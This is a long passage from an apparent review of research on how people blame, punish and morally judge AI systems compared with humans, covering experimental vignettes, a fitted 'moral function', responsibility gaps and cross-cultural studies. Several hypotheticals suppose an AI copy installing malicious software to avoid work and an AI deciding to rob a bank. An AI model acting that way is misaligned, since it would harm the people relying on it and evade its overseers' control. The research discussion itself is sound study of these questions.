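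Between the experiments, Manoli and colleagues also gave the assistant a name, broadened the groups, and asked everyone to rate both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have protected the reputation of humans in the second experiment.

Research by Longoni and coworkers, which Manoli and colleagues describe, gives stronger support for a real difference. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, people generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs with similar jobs more than they generalised from one human's failure to other humans. The AI and human groups were comparable, but the failures were mistakes in government welfare programmes, so the result may not apply to deliberate wrongdoing.

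Judging many AIs by one can also be sensible. If a thousand offices use copies of the same model, and one copy installs malicious software to get out of work, the other 999 offices have good reason to worry. Suspicion of an unrelated system from another company is harder to justify. Manoli and colleagues asked only about broad groups, so their results don't show whether people make this distinction.

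### Paying to punish a machine

Giving up money to punish an AI is a more serious commitment than giving it 74 points of blame, which costs a participant nothing. It is also harder to explain, because the machine won't suffer from the punishment. In experiments published in 2026, Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* found that people paid to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. According to Dolan, people were also equally angry at both.

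People may feel less satisfied that justice has been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Eng and Yam found this in their first main study, but two further studies repeated only some of the findings. Eng and Yam therefore conclude that punishing machines doesn't *consistently* restore a sense of justice.

Punishing a machine might fail for two reasons. People who punish for retribution want the offender to suffer, which a machine can't do. People who punish to communicate want the offender to understand that it did wrong, and a machine may not understand that. If these are the obstacles, punishment should work better when the machine seems to suffer or to learn its lesson. Dolan reports that people had a stronger sense that justice was done when a machine responded to punishment by sounding hurt or promising to make fairer offers.

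An algorithm's promise to make fairer offers could be true, since engineers can change how it divides money, and the change could protect the next person who deals with it. Sounding hurt doesn't change how the algorithm behaves, but a company could quickly add that tone to its software and leave customers feeling that they had got justice. Dolan's article suggests that organisations may need systems that can communicate accountability. Such systems would be useful only if somebody checked that their behaviour had changed.

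It is less clear why people pay to punish a machine. Perhaps they react to unfairness before they think about who or what is responsible. They may also want to refuse an unfair deal on principle, which doesn't require an offender who can feel anything. How human the machine seems may matter too. In earlier research by Yam and coworkers, which Joo cites, people were more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seemed more human.

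By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that participants were less keen to punish an algorithm than a person for discrimination. They attributed this to people seeing less free will in an algorithm. The two sets of findings may differ because people suspect a human who discriminates of prejudice. Another possible reason is that people wanted to retaliate against the machines in Eng and Yam's research, whereas someone who reads about discrimination is judging a wrong done to somebody else. A person who has just been cheated may care less about whether the cheat had free will.

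### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers worried about blame for machines before psychologists had much data on it. Their argument is that a sufficiently autonomous machine could do serious harm for which nobody deserves blame. It is easiest to see with a military robot that learns from experience and then kills civilians:

1. Someone deserves blame for harm only if they could have foreseen or controlled what caused it.
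2. The programmers and commanders could not foresee or control what the robot would do.
3. The robot is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame or punishment.
4. So nobody deserves blame or punishment for the deaths.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, discusses it as an objection to using autonomous robots in war and says the fullest version is in Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. The second step of the argument is the easiest to dispute, because a commander who sends out a robot knowing it is unpredictable has taken a foreseeable risk, even if nobody could have predicted which civilians it would kill.

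Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible when the AI had chosen the means itself. But the responsibility gap is an argument about who deserves blame. The experiments measure whom people blame, and people may be blaming someone who doesn't deserve it.

The developer in their stories is also a poor test of the argument, which concerns harm that happens even though everyone has been careful. A developer who ignores a warning or fails to test a product properly has done something wrong, so there is no gap in responsibility. A better story would describe a developer who ran every test that experts recommend, found nothing, and released an AI that robbed a bank anyway. If people still gave this developer about 80 points of blame, they would be holding it responsible for something it could not reasonably have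 prevented.

The version in which Henry only talks about his political plans comes closer to a real responsibility gap. He breaks no rule and asks for nothing illegal, and the story mentions no developer. Participants still gave him 49.4 points of blame. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could therefore use Carro and Lagnado's results as evidence of a danger that people will blame whoever happens to be nearby. In another example, the drivers of partly automated cars got most of the blame for crashes they could hardly avoid.

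Participants also rejected the argument's third step in practice, if not in theory, since they gave the AI about 73 points of blame whether or not a careless developer was also at fault. This counts against Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people play down a robot's guilt to avoid excusing a human. When people rate the two separately, they seem quite willing to blame both.

People may still feel that justice has not quite been done after they blame a machine and even pay to punish it. This gap in punishment is a different problem from the one the philosophers described, because it would exist even if the machine were fully to blame.

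In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch (2019) discuss AIs that buy illegal drugs, crash financial markets or run over pedestrians. They argue that criminal law falls short when an AI causes certain kinds of harm and no human criminal can be identified behind it. One solution they explore is to hold the AI itself criminally liable.

Critics of legal personhood for AIs object that a machine can't suffer and has no money to compensate its victims. Defenders reply that the law already treats corporations as persons, and corporations can't suffer either. But a corporation has assets to lose and managers who will try to avoid losing them, while an AI's owner would have to pay any fine imposed on it.

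Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) cite growing evidence that people will blame an AI itself, but find that little research has examined what the public expects about punishing AI. Someone who blames an AI may want a court to convict it, or may only want it switched off and the people it harmed repaid.

People can blame a machine and still demand a remedy from its maker. Carro and Lagnado describe two American teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025 after becoming emotionally dependent on AI chatbots. Their families blamed the chatbots but sued the companies that made them.

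## Why are humans and AIs judged differently?

People judge a driverless car that swerves into a pedestrian more harshly than a human driver who does the same, but they judge a biased hiring algorithm slightly less harshly than a biased manager. A general dislike of machines could explain the reaction to the car but not the reaction to the algorithm. Out-group bias can't explain both reactions either. People tend to punish outsiders more severely than members of their own group, even at age six, but if they treated machines as outsiders, they would judge the algorithm more harshly too.

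Hidalgo and colleagues mention the out-group idea but conclude instead that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". They base this on an equation fitted to more than 27,000 responses.

### An equation for wrongness

They call the equation a moral function. It predicts how wrong a participant will find an action from how harmful and how intentional that participant thinks it was:

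W = B1·H + B2·I + B3·H·I + η + ε

W is wrongness, which runs from 0 (extremely right) through 0.5 (neither wrong nor right) to 1 (extremely wrong). H is harm and I is intention, and both run from 0 (none at all) to 1 (extreme). The term η differs from person to person, because some people judge everything harshly and others judge everything mildly. Whatever the equation can't explain goes into ε. Hidalgo and colleagues estimated the three weights separately for machines and humans:

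| Weight | Machines | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (B1) | 0.345 | 0.182 |
| Intention (B2) | −0.168 | −0.163 |
| Harm × intention (B3) | 0.303 | 0.513 |

Because the equation multiplies harm by intention, the effect of extra harm depends on how intentional the action seems. Each extra unit of harm adds this much to wrongness:

- Machines: 0.345 + 0.303·I
- Humans: 0.182 + 0.513·I

If an action looks mostly accidental, with an intention rating of 0.2, raising the harm rating by 0.5 raises wrongness by 0.5 × (0.345 + 0.303 × 0.2), or about 0.20, for a machine, but only by about 0.14 for a human. If the action looks deliberate, with an intention rating of 0.9, the same extra harm adds 0.31 for a machine and 0.32 for a human. Extra harm counts more against the machine when the intention rating is below about 0.78, and more against the human when it is above that. This crossing point is imprecise,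 since it moves to about 0.86 when the analysis allows for differences between participants.

People consider intention when they judge machines, but give it less weight than when they judge humans. For a very harmful action (H = 0.9), raising intention from 0.2 to 0.9 adds about 0.21 to the judged wrongness of a human's action and 0.07 to that of a machine's. When there is little harm, intention makes an action look better, presumably because people admire someone who helps on purpose more than someone who helps by luck.

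When there is no harm, only B2 matters, and it is almost the same for machines and humans. So if humans get more credit for good deeds, it may be mainly because people see more intention in what humans do. Hidalgo told City Journal that people tend to take a machine's improvements for granted.

### Mostly harm, for both

People judge both humans and machines mainly by harm, and intention changes how much the harm counts, especially for humans. Harm alone explains more than 40% of the variation in wrongness ratings for both, while intention alone explains at most 2%. The 2% figure slightly understates intention's effect, because intention makes bad actions look worse and good ones look better, and these effects partly cancel out when all the stories are pooled. But even a model that includes harm, intention and their product explains only 48% of the variation for humans and 43% for machines.

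Harm in this equation also differs slightly from outcome, because it is a participant's opinion of how harmful the action was. People rate an identical accident as more harmful when the car is driverless, and their ratings of intention change with the agent too. Hidalgo and colleagues call using such ratings as if they described the story itself a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even the people who make it don't believe.

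The assumption matters because the equation compares humans and machines at equal ratings of harm. If people exaggerate the harm done by driverless cars, a rating of 0.5 stands for a milder accident when a driverless car causes it than when a human driver does. People may also rate a swerve as more harmful or more deliberate because they already think it was wrong. Kupfer describes a related habit in judgements of humans, where people infer that someone was careless because the harm was severe.

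An experiment that varies the outcome directly avoids these problems. Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, showed 360 people sketches of a vehicle that can't stop in time. The vehicle either hits an obstacle, which kills the person inside, or runs over one, two or five pedestrians. Each participant rated how justifiable these choices were for a human driver or for an autonomous car.

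If people judged machines by outcomes and humans by intentions, the number of deaths should have affected their judgments of the car more than their judgments of the human driver. The first experiment weakly supported this, but the second didn't confirm it. In both, people gave better ratings when more lives were spared, whether the human or the car was driving, and they found the human's choice more justifiable than the same choice by the car.

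People don't judge machines by outcomes alone. In a study by Sundvall and colleagues, participants preferred a robot that saved one innocent fisherman to a robot that saved two drunk motorboaters. Stuart and Kneer found some signs that people blame a robot less when it does more harm.

Whether the slogan is right about humans depends on which question researchers ask. Kupfer describes experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which people called an action wrong mainly if the agent wanted and expected to cause harm, whether or not any harm followed. How much they blamed or punished the agent depended much more on the outcome. The moral function predicts how wrong people find an action, so even if it is accurate, it may not predict well how much they blame a driver after a crash.

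### Fully deliberate or not at all

Hidalgo and colleagues' second claim is that people tend to see a human's action as either fully deliberate or not deliberate at all. Their ratings of human intention therefore cluster at the two ends of the scale, while their ratings of machine intention cluster in the middle. For example, people tend to think that a human cleaner who mops the floor with a flag does it on purpose, and that a human operator who plays the wrong anthem has made a mistake. They give a machine a rating closer to the middle in both cases.

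People may see a moderate amount of intention in everything a machine does. This would explain why they completely excuse a driver who swerves to avoid a tree, but not quite a self-driving car that does the same. In biased hiring, they judge the machine less harshly than a human manager because they see the manager's decisions as fully intended.

However, someone who doesn't know what it would mean for an excavator to intend something may well choose the middle of the scale. In earlier studies that Malle and Scheutz describe, 25% to 35% of participants either denied that a robot had moral capacities or held its programmers responsible. If many of Hidalgo and colleagues' participants felt the same way, confusion about the question could partly explain why ratings cluster in the middle.

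The equation also has exceptions. In two of the book's stories about killing someone by mistake, one of them involving a suspected terrorist, people rated the harm and wrongness very high, yet judged the machine more harshly than the human. Hidalgo and colleagues say that people generally judge machines more harshly for physical harm and humans more harshly for unfairness. They report that differences in perceived intention explain most of the harshness about unfairness but not the harshness about physical harm. Their theory is therefore weakest for accidents and disasters, the cases in which people judge machines most harshly.

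### A machine called Alice

If people judge machines differently because they see a different kind of mind in them, describing a machine's mind as more humanlike should make people judge it more like a human. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested this with 625 people in the UK. Participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines, each described as high or low in agency (planning and acting) and in experience (feeling). They then rated how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's actions were in nine stories, most of them from the book, such as the excavator, the tsunami and the falling tree.

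The researchers fitted the moral function to the new ratings. Experience made no consistent difference, so they ended up with one equation for machines with low agency, one for machines with high agency and one for the human:

- Low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380·H + 0.222·I
- High-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215·H + 0.222·I + 0.310·H·I
- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204·H + 0.372·I + 0.226·H·I

For a severe accident, with harm at 0.9 and intention at 0.1, these equations predict a wrongness rating of 0.56 for the low-agency machine, 0.44 for the high-agency machine and 0.40 for the human. Averaged over all combinations of harm and intention, the gap between the machine and human ratings is about 0.07 for the low-agency machine and 0.03 for the high-agency machine.

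In these equations, intention always makes an action look worse, but in the book it could also make an action look better. This is probably because none of the nine stories involves a good deed, and participants rated only how wrong the action was.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that when people see more agency in a machine, they give less weight to harm and more to intention, as they do when judging humans. The conclusion about harm is fairly secure, but the one about intention is not, because the researchers' equations leave out a term that links higher agency to a lower weight for intention. They kept only the terms that were statistically significant in both versions of their analysis. If that term is put back, then at the median harm rating of 0.4, higher agency leaves the weight of intention almost unchanged in one version and reduces it in the other.

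Another of their results does not fit well with the idea that people judge machines by outcomes. Harm and intention together explained 51% of the variation in wrongness ratings for the human Alice but only 27% for the machines. If people judged machines only by what they did, their ratings of machines should be easy to predict. Part of the difference comes from pooling four different machines. But when the analysis allowed for some participants being harsher than others in general, the figure rose from 27% to 50% for the machines and only from 51% to 58% for the human. People seem to differ more in how harshly they judge machines overall than in how harshly they judge a human.

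Agency may also have mattered more than experience only because all nine stories are about something Alice does. The ability to feel could matter more in a story about how somebody treats her. The researchers add that particular feelings, such as guilt and remorse, might affect how people judge a wrongdoer even if the general ability to feel does not.

Other studies in which a machine seemed more human can't separate the effects of agency from those of experience. When Joo gave an AI a name and a hobby, participants saw more agency and more experience in it. In Mayer and colleagues' second experiment, the text named the car Alina and described it as if it had thoughts. People rated Alina's choices as more justifiable than those of a nameless car, but less justifiable than a human driver's.

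### What the robot looks like

A picture might have a similar effect to a description. Malle and Scheutz illustrated the mine-train story with a drawing of a repairman, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot or an AI built into a console. The text about the two robots was identical.

In the first experiment, 633 people rated how much blame the agent deserved, out of 100. They gave the repairman 47.9 points for diverting the train and 27.8 for doing nothing. The pattern was reversed for the mechanical robot, which got 24.0 points for diverting the train and 31.4 for doing nothing. The humanoid robot's ratings resembled the repairman's, and it got about ten more points for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

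These figures come from the half of participants who read about "switching" the train. Among the other half, who read about directing it "toward the single miner", the difference between the repairman and the mechanical robot disappeared.

Malle and Scheutz also didn't consistently get the same results when they repeated the experiment. In the second experiment, with 941 people, participants blamed every agent more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. In the third, with 423 people, the mechanical robot again got slightly more blame for doing nothing (38.7 against 33.6), but the contrast with the repairman was not statistically significant (p = .08).

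Malle and Scheutz tentatively conclude that people make different moral demands only of robots that look mechanical. But the direct comparison between the two robots in the first experiment wasn't significant (p = .11).

The strangest result is that the console's blame ratings followed the same pattern as the repairman's, even though the console looks less human than either robot. If a more human appearance led to more humanlike judgements, the console's ratings should have differed most from the repairman's. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people have a mental picture of a robot from films but none of an "AI", and so rely on their general sense of right and wrong when judging one.

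### Reasons people can imagine

People may judge a human less harshly because they can think of good reasons for what the human did. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz tested this in *AI in the Sky* with a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Military commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are about to carry out a suicide bombing, but the missile may also kill a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the strike or cancels it.

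In the first study, with 720 participants, 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel the strike and 15% thought he was wrong to launch it. For the drone and the AI combined, 20% thought cancelling was wrong and 28% thought launching was wrong. After adjusting for overall differences between the agents and between the decisions, the pilot also got 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the machines got 7.2 points more for launching.

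People apparently hold the pilot, the AI and the drone to the same norm about launching the strike, so a difference in norms doesn't seem to explain why they blame the three differently for breaking it. In two more studies, the researchers asked participants what the agent should do before telling them what it did. About 83% said the pilot should launch the strike, 83% said the AI should and 80% said the drone should.

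Malle and colleagues think the chain of command explains the difference. A human pilot who launches the strike has the excuse of following orders, while one who cancels it is defying them. People may not think of a machine as having superiors in that sense.

Participants normally gave the pilot over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching. This gap fell to 8.5 points when the commanders had given him full authority to decide, but the reduction wasn't quite significant (p = .07). In another version, which called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer reliable.

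The researchers also excluded people who didn't accept that a machine could make moral decisions from the analysis of the first study. This removed 51% of those who read about the drone and 29% of those who read about the AI, but nobody who read about the pilot, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike. Malle and colleagues reply that most of the people they excluded gave the machine little or no blame, so including them would not have changed the pattern.

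*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) extends the idea beyond the army. People can imagine being a repairman with seconds to decide whether to kill a colleague, so they make allowances for him. They make none for a robot in the same position because they can't imagine its experience. If this is right, a machine that explains its reasons should get some of the same allowances.

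An earlier draft with the same title makes the explanation less certain. Scheutz and Malle told 199 people the mine-train story but made it clear that the train slows down because it hits the single miner. With this wording, people gave both the repairman and the robot about twice as much blame for diverting the train (41.6) as for doing nothing (21.5). The repairman's distress should still have been easier to imagine than the robot's, so it isn't clear why the difference between the two agents disappeared. Scheutz and Malle suggest that readers of the original story may have thought the repairman used the miner as a means to slow the train, while the robot killed him as a side effect.

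Participants then judged the other agent in the same situation. Of those who judged the repairman first, 14% said he was wrong to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who judged him after the robot. Scheutz and Malle speculate that standing by looks passive and machinelike to someone who has just read about a robot doing it, and that people expect better of a human. In most other experiments, each participant reads about only one agent and has to rely on memory for a standard of comparison.

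### Too competent, or not competent enough

Another explanation is that people expect machines to be more capable than humans. A self-driving car that has cameras on every side and never gets tired might seem able to prevent more accidents than a human driver, so people may blame it more when one happens.

There is some evidence that people think machines foresee more than humans do. In one of Carro and Lagnado's bank stories, participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 67.9 out of 100, and that of its user, Henry, at 38.1. But the AI had decided to rob the bank, so it was bound to know more about the robbery than Henry did. The driving studies fit the explanation less well, because participants in Awad and colleagues' and Franklin and colleagues' studies didn't expect the machine to be the better driver.

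People might instead judge machines harshly because they think machines are less competent. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues found some support for this in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, which reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In the main story, a human or robot doctor decides whether to turn off life support for a patient who has been in a coma for five years and will probably never wake up. People approved less of turning it off when the doctor was a robot, but approved equally of human and robot doctors who left it on. An AI that only recommended turning it off also got lower approval.

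The gap shrank when the researchers varied how competent the doctor was. Another study suggested that people also disapproved of the AI's decision because they didn't expect the AI to be able to explain it. There was no gap when a conscious patient asked to die and the doctor gave a lethal injection.

Laakasuo and colleagues say that existing theories don't predict when the gap appears and disappears, but doubts about the robot's competence plausibly explain it. If the robot is wrong about Andy's chances, turning off the ventilator kills someone who might have recovered, whereas leaving it on gives doctors time to notice the mistake. When a conscious patient asks to die, the patient has already made the decision, so less depends on the robot's judgement.

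### Accidents, gambles and biased managers

These explanations fit some of the main findings much better than others:

| Explanation | Accidents | Gambles | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge humans by intentions and machines by outcomes | Fits | Fits a failure, but not a success | Fits |
| People grant humans justifications | Fits | Fits, except for the safe choice | Fits only if people also imagine bad reasons |
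| People expect machines to be more competent | Fits | Fits a failure, but not a success | Fails |
| People doubt that machines are competent | Fits | Fits | Fails |

The slogan can't explain why the tsunami algorithm got less credit than the politician when everyone survived. The moral function explains this better, because intention makes a harmless action look better and people saw more intention in the politician's action. But Hidalgo and colleagues fitted the function to these same stories, so its fit with them is weak evidence for it. The function also doesn't explain why people see less intention in an algorithm's good deed.

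The justification account explains the judgments of the swerving car and the two gambles well, since most people can imagine flinching as a tree falls or hoping to save a whole town. The account doesn't explain why people judged the politician and the algorithm alike when they made the safe choice, since a politician's reasons for caution are easy to imagine too. Awad and colleagues also found that when a human and a machine share control of a car and both make a mistake, people blame the human more. The account has trouble explaining this, because anyone can imagine losing concentration while a machine drives.

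High expectations could explain why people condemn an algorithm whose gamble fails, but not why they give it less credit when the gamble works. Doubts about its competence explain more, because people who don't trust the algorithm may attribute its success to luck. Those doubts should matter less when it makes the safe choice, which doesn't depend on skill. Neither explanation accounts for why people judge an algorithm less harshly than a manager for discrimination. People who expect an algorithm to be objective should be especially angry when it is biased, and people who think it incompetent have no reason to be gentler with it.

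The most promising of these explanations is a broader version of the justification account, in which people imagine both good and bad reasons for what a human does. They can imagine that a driver was startled or that a manager was prejudiced, but they have little to imagine when the agent is a machine. This would also explain why the gap between judgments of a taxi driver and a self-driving car disappeared once Stojilović and colleagues told participants what each had wanted and foreseen. It doesn't explain why people became even less outraged at the AI when Forstmann and Sonder explained where a bank's bias came from.

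All of these ideas are also easy to adjust to fit the results afterward. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* suggests that people condemn an AI driver more strongly than a human one because they think it can only follow its program. Xu and colleagues used much the same belief, that an algorithm has less free will, to explain why people want to punish it less. Laakasuo and colleagues did state their hypotheses before collecting data, but none held up consistently across the eight experiments.

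## Do the findings hold across countries, samples and methods?

Most of the experiments so far involve people in the United States or Europe who read short stories on a screen. If people judge machines and humans differently because they can't imagine a machine's reasons, the same differences should appear in other countries. They may not appear there if they come from local beliefs about robots or from the way researchers write their stories.

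### Japan and the United States

People in different cultures seem to work out how much blame an agent deserves in much the same way. Rules about what an agent may do and beliefs about what a robot is vary more with religion and tradition. Komatsu and colleagues therefore predicted that Japanese and American participants would show the same pattern of blame but disagree about what a robot may do and whether it makes sense to judge one morally.

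The main comparison used a grimmer version of the mine-train story, in which a repairman or robot has to open a chute to save the four miners. Opening it drops a load of coal onto the track and sends another miner to his death. The participants were 811 students in Japan and 518 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States.

| Result | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to judge the robot morally | 18.7% | 25.1% |
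| Human may open the chute | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Robot may open the chute | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Extra blame for a robot that does nothing, compared with a human | 0.42 standard deviations | 0.24 standard deviations |

People who refused to judge the robot said, for example, that it has no moral compass or only follows its program, mostly when explaining their blame ratings. In a separate experiment with 503 people in Japan, 15.4% raised such objections about blame and 7.1% about what the robot was allowed to do. This difference makes sense because a robot can follow a rule without being the sort of thing that deserves blame for breaking it.

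Japanese participants gave the robot more freedom than the human to sacrifice someone, while Americans treated the two about the same. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this because people in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, so a person there may have more to lose by sacrificing somebody. A robot has no such relationships to protect. The results fit this idea, but the experiment didn't measure anyone's relationships.

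Across the two countries combined, participants blamed the human and the robot about equally for opening the chute (41.2 and 42.4 out of 100), but blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing (23.7 against 14.3). The pattern did not differ reliably between the countries. However, the gap was not statistically significant among Americans alone, consistent with the weak replications of the original mine-train study. The experiment therefore supports a shared pattern but does not show that it is equally strong in both countries.

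The researchers also left out everyone who refused to judge the robot, so their results describe only people who accept that a robot can do wrong. Age could be a problem too, since the Japanese students averaged about 21 and the Americans about 37. But participants in the separate Japanese experiment averaged 46, and they also gave the robot more freedom to act and blamed it more for doing nothing.

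### India, China and elsewhere

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, 2023) found that participants in India held an AI, its programmer and its producer more responsible than participants in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD did. Indians may hold everyone more responsible, so this result alone doesn't show that they judge machines more harshly than they judge humans.

Bigman and Gray's North American participants objected to machines making life-or-death decisions, and so did participants in China in the two experiments in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's advice.

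Researchers need to include a version of the story in which a human makes the decision in every country. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* cites evidence that Chinese participants make more deontological judgements than Western ones, even when no machine is involved. A Chinese sample could therefore condemn a robot for sacrificing someone more than an American sample does because it disapproves more of such sacrifices, whoever makes them.

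Familiar ideas about national attitudes to robots are also a poor guide. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* describes a survey of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan and Korea view robots less positively than people in countries such as the United States and France, despite Japan's reputation for being fond of robots. Komatsu and colleagues' Japanese participants, however, trusted the robot more than the Americans did and thought robots were more capable of feeling. Neither difference predicted what people thought the robot was allowed to do.

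### Differences between people in one country

Hidalgo and colleagues compared their American participants by gender, education, ethnicity and religion, adjusting for which stories each person had read. Men judged the actions of both humans and machines to be less wrong than women did, and were more willing to replace people with machines. Participants with a degree were also more lenient than those who had only finished high school, and the difference was largest when people with a graduate degree judged machines. African American, Asian and Hispanic participants saw more intention in machines than white participants did.

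Each of these characteristics typically shifted ratings by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the shifts can add up. On average, a religious Hispanic man would rate a machine's intention 0.16 higher than a white woman who isn't religious would.

A shift of 0.05 is about as large as the average gap between a human and a machine, which is 0.03 to 0.07 in Zhang and colleagues' equations. Who takes part could therefore matter, but only if a group judges humans and machines differently. If men are equally lenient towards both, a mostly male sample will give lower ratings but the same gap.

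General attitudes to robots may matter less than one would expect. In Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser experiment, how much people liked or feared robots didn't reliably predict how much they blamed the robot. Older participants blamed it slightly less than younger ones (a correlation of −0.20).

### What two reviews say about responsibility

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. It combined 468 results from 146 of these studies using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

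People held artificial partners less responsible than human ones (g = −0.51, 95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.30). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 70% of people judging a human partner would give a responsibility rating above the average for an artificial one. This agrees with the bank-hacking stories, in which a human got more blame than an AI in every role.

The result comes from only 12 studies, too few to compare car accidents with biased hiring or gambles. It also combines credit with blame and leaves out judgments of wrongness. Participants had to deal with the partner themselves, or imagine doing so, whereas someone who reads about a mine train is a bystander. We therefore can't tell from the review whether people judge a driverless car more harshly than a driver.

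Zhou and colleagues found no reliable sign that age, gender or continent changed the results. But they could only compare whole studies with each other, not people within the same study. They found no eligible studies from Africa or South America.

*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies of whether people see machines as moral agents. It concludes that people grant machines "partial" moral agency, which depends on factors such as how human the machine seems, the observer's age and culture, and whether the stakes are high, as in war.

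Few of these studies measured perceived moral agency directly, because a scale for it is new, so Tok and colleagues also relied on signs of it, such as blame. Such signs are a reasonable way to find out whether people treat machines as moral agents at all. But if blame is the evidence that people see a machine as a moral agent, it can't also show that they blame the machine because they see it that way.

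### Reading about a machine and meeting one

The most worrying result in Zhou and colleagues' review concerns imagined encounters, the method that most of this research uses. In the nine studies that used this method, people held the artificial partner much less responsible than the human one (g = −0.63). In the three studies with a live encounter, the difference was smaller (g = −0.19) and not statistically significant.

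The estimate for live encounters comes from only three studies, and the true difference could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.21. All the imagined encounters also took place online and all the live ones in a laboratory, so the setting could explain why the results differ. But ratings of a partner's empathy, rapport and similar qualities followed the same pattern, with artificial partners scoring much lower than humans in imagined encounters (−0.71) and about the same in live ones (0.08).

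Studies in which people read about robots and studies in which they interact with them give similar results on blame. In an experiment described by Komatsu and colleagues, about two thirds of people who interacted with a robot that committed a mild moral violation held it morally accountable. About two thirds of people who read about a robot in a dilemma are also willing to blame it.

A short story also leaves out how a machine behaves while making its decision. Readers may read only that "the AI decided to operate." *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people in China rated a chatbot after a brief exchange with it. Their trust depended on how well its communication style suited the seriousness of the situation.

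Hidalgo and colleagues defend the use of stories by arguing that most people will learn about robots' actions from the news or social media. This defence works well for a crash that people read about, but less well for a customer whose own bank turns them down and who will decide whether to complain.

### One story, one word and one kind of participant

Researchers often draw conclusions about a whole kind of situation from a single story. The driving experiment described six accidents, and people blamed the human more than the driverless car only in the one with the stopped bus. A researcher who had used that story alone would have been wrong about the other five. Recruiting thousands more readers would have made the result for that story more precise, but wouldn't have shown how people judge the other accidents.

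The word a study uses for the machine also matters. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) found that Americans see different amounts of mind and morality in different kinds of AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the context. This is another reason to be cautious when comparing the tsunami algorithm with the fertiliser robot.

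Describing the AI's role differently can have an even larger effect. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports an experiment with 300 people who read about a legal decision in which an AI played a small, moderate or large part. Ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76 out of 7 as its part grew, while ratings of the human's fell from 5.56 to 3.87. Participants were partly repeating what they had read about who was in control. When a story leaves this out, readers have to guess, and they may guess differently for each machine.

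Online volunteers may also show larger gaps than the public. In Awad and colleagues' study, which used news articles about shared-car crashes, the gap in blame was about four times as large among Mechanical Turk users as in a representative sample. This is a good reason to distrust the size of gaps measured only on Mechanical Turk, including most of those in *How Humans Judge Machines*.

Participants also differ in the robot they imagine. Komatsu and colleagues showed people six pictures of robots and asked which was closest to the one they had imagined. All the Japanese participants chose a picture, and they chose machine-like robots more often than the Americans did. About 10% of the Americans said they had imagined no particular robot. People's choice of picture was unrelated to how much they blamed the robot. However, they chose it after reading the story, and may have picked whichever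 looked most plausible rather than recalling what they had imagined.

Many of the experiments predate the spread of chatbots. When Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* found that people who were more familiar with an AI saw more moral agency in it. If familiarity causes this, people may now blame AIs more than they did in 2020. But the link could also arise because people who already see AI as humanlike use it more.

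Familiarity with the technology doesn't seem to remove the objection to an AI making moral decisions. In the first of the Chinese driving experiments, 55.5% of participants said they had experience with fully self-driving vehicles, yet the sample as a whole still preferred that a human decide. Some may have been thinking of ordinary driver assistance, such as automatic parking, which doesn't involve choosing whom to hit.

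### Do people mean that the robot "knew"?

People say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold without believing it has thoughts. If participants speak as loosely about robots, their answers about what a robot knew or intended are weaker evidence than they appear.

In the fertiliser experiment, Stuart and Kneer tested whether participants were speaking loosely when they said that a robot knew something. After the main questions, participants saw four statements on one screen and rated how far they agreed with each. The statements were that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. Someone speaking loosely should have preferred "knew" in quotation marks or "had information" when Jarvis was a robot. Participants showed no stronger preference for those wordings with the robot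 than with the employee or the company (p = .390).

Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really attribute knowledge to robots. But the statements don't exclude one another, since anyone who knows something also has information about it. A participant who thinks the robot merely stores data could agree with all four statements to be cooperative, especially because half of the stories include the words "Jarvis knows this". Stuart and Kneer also cite a study by Banks in which about 60% of people, when asked directly, said that a particular robot had no mind.

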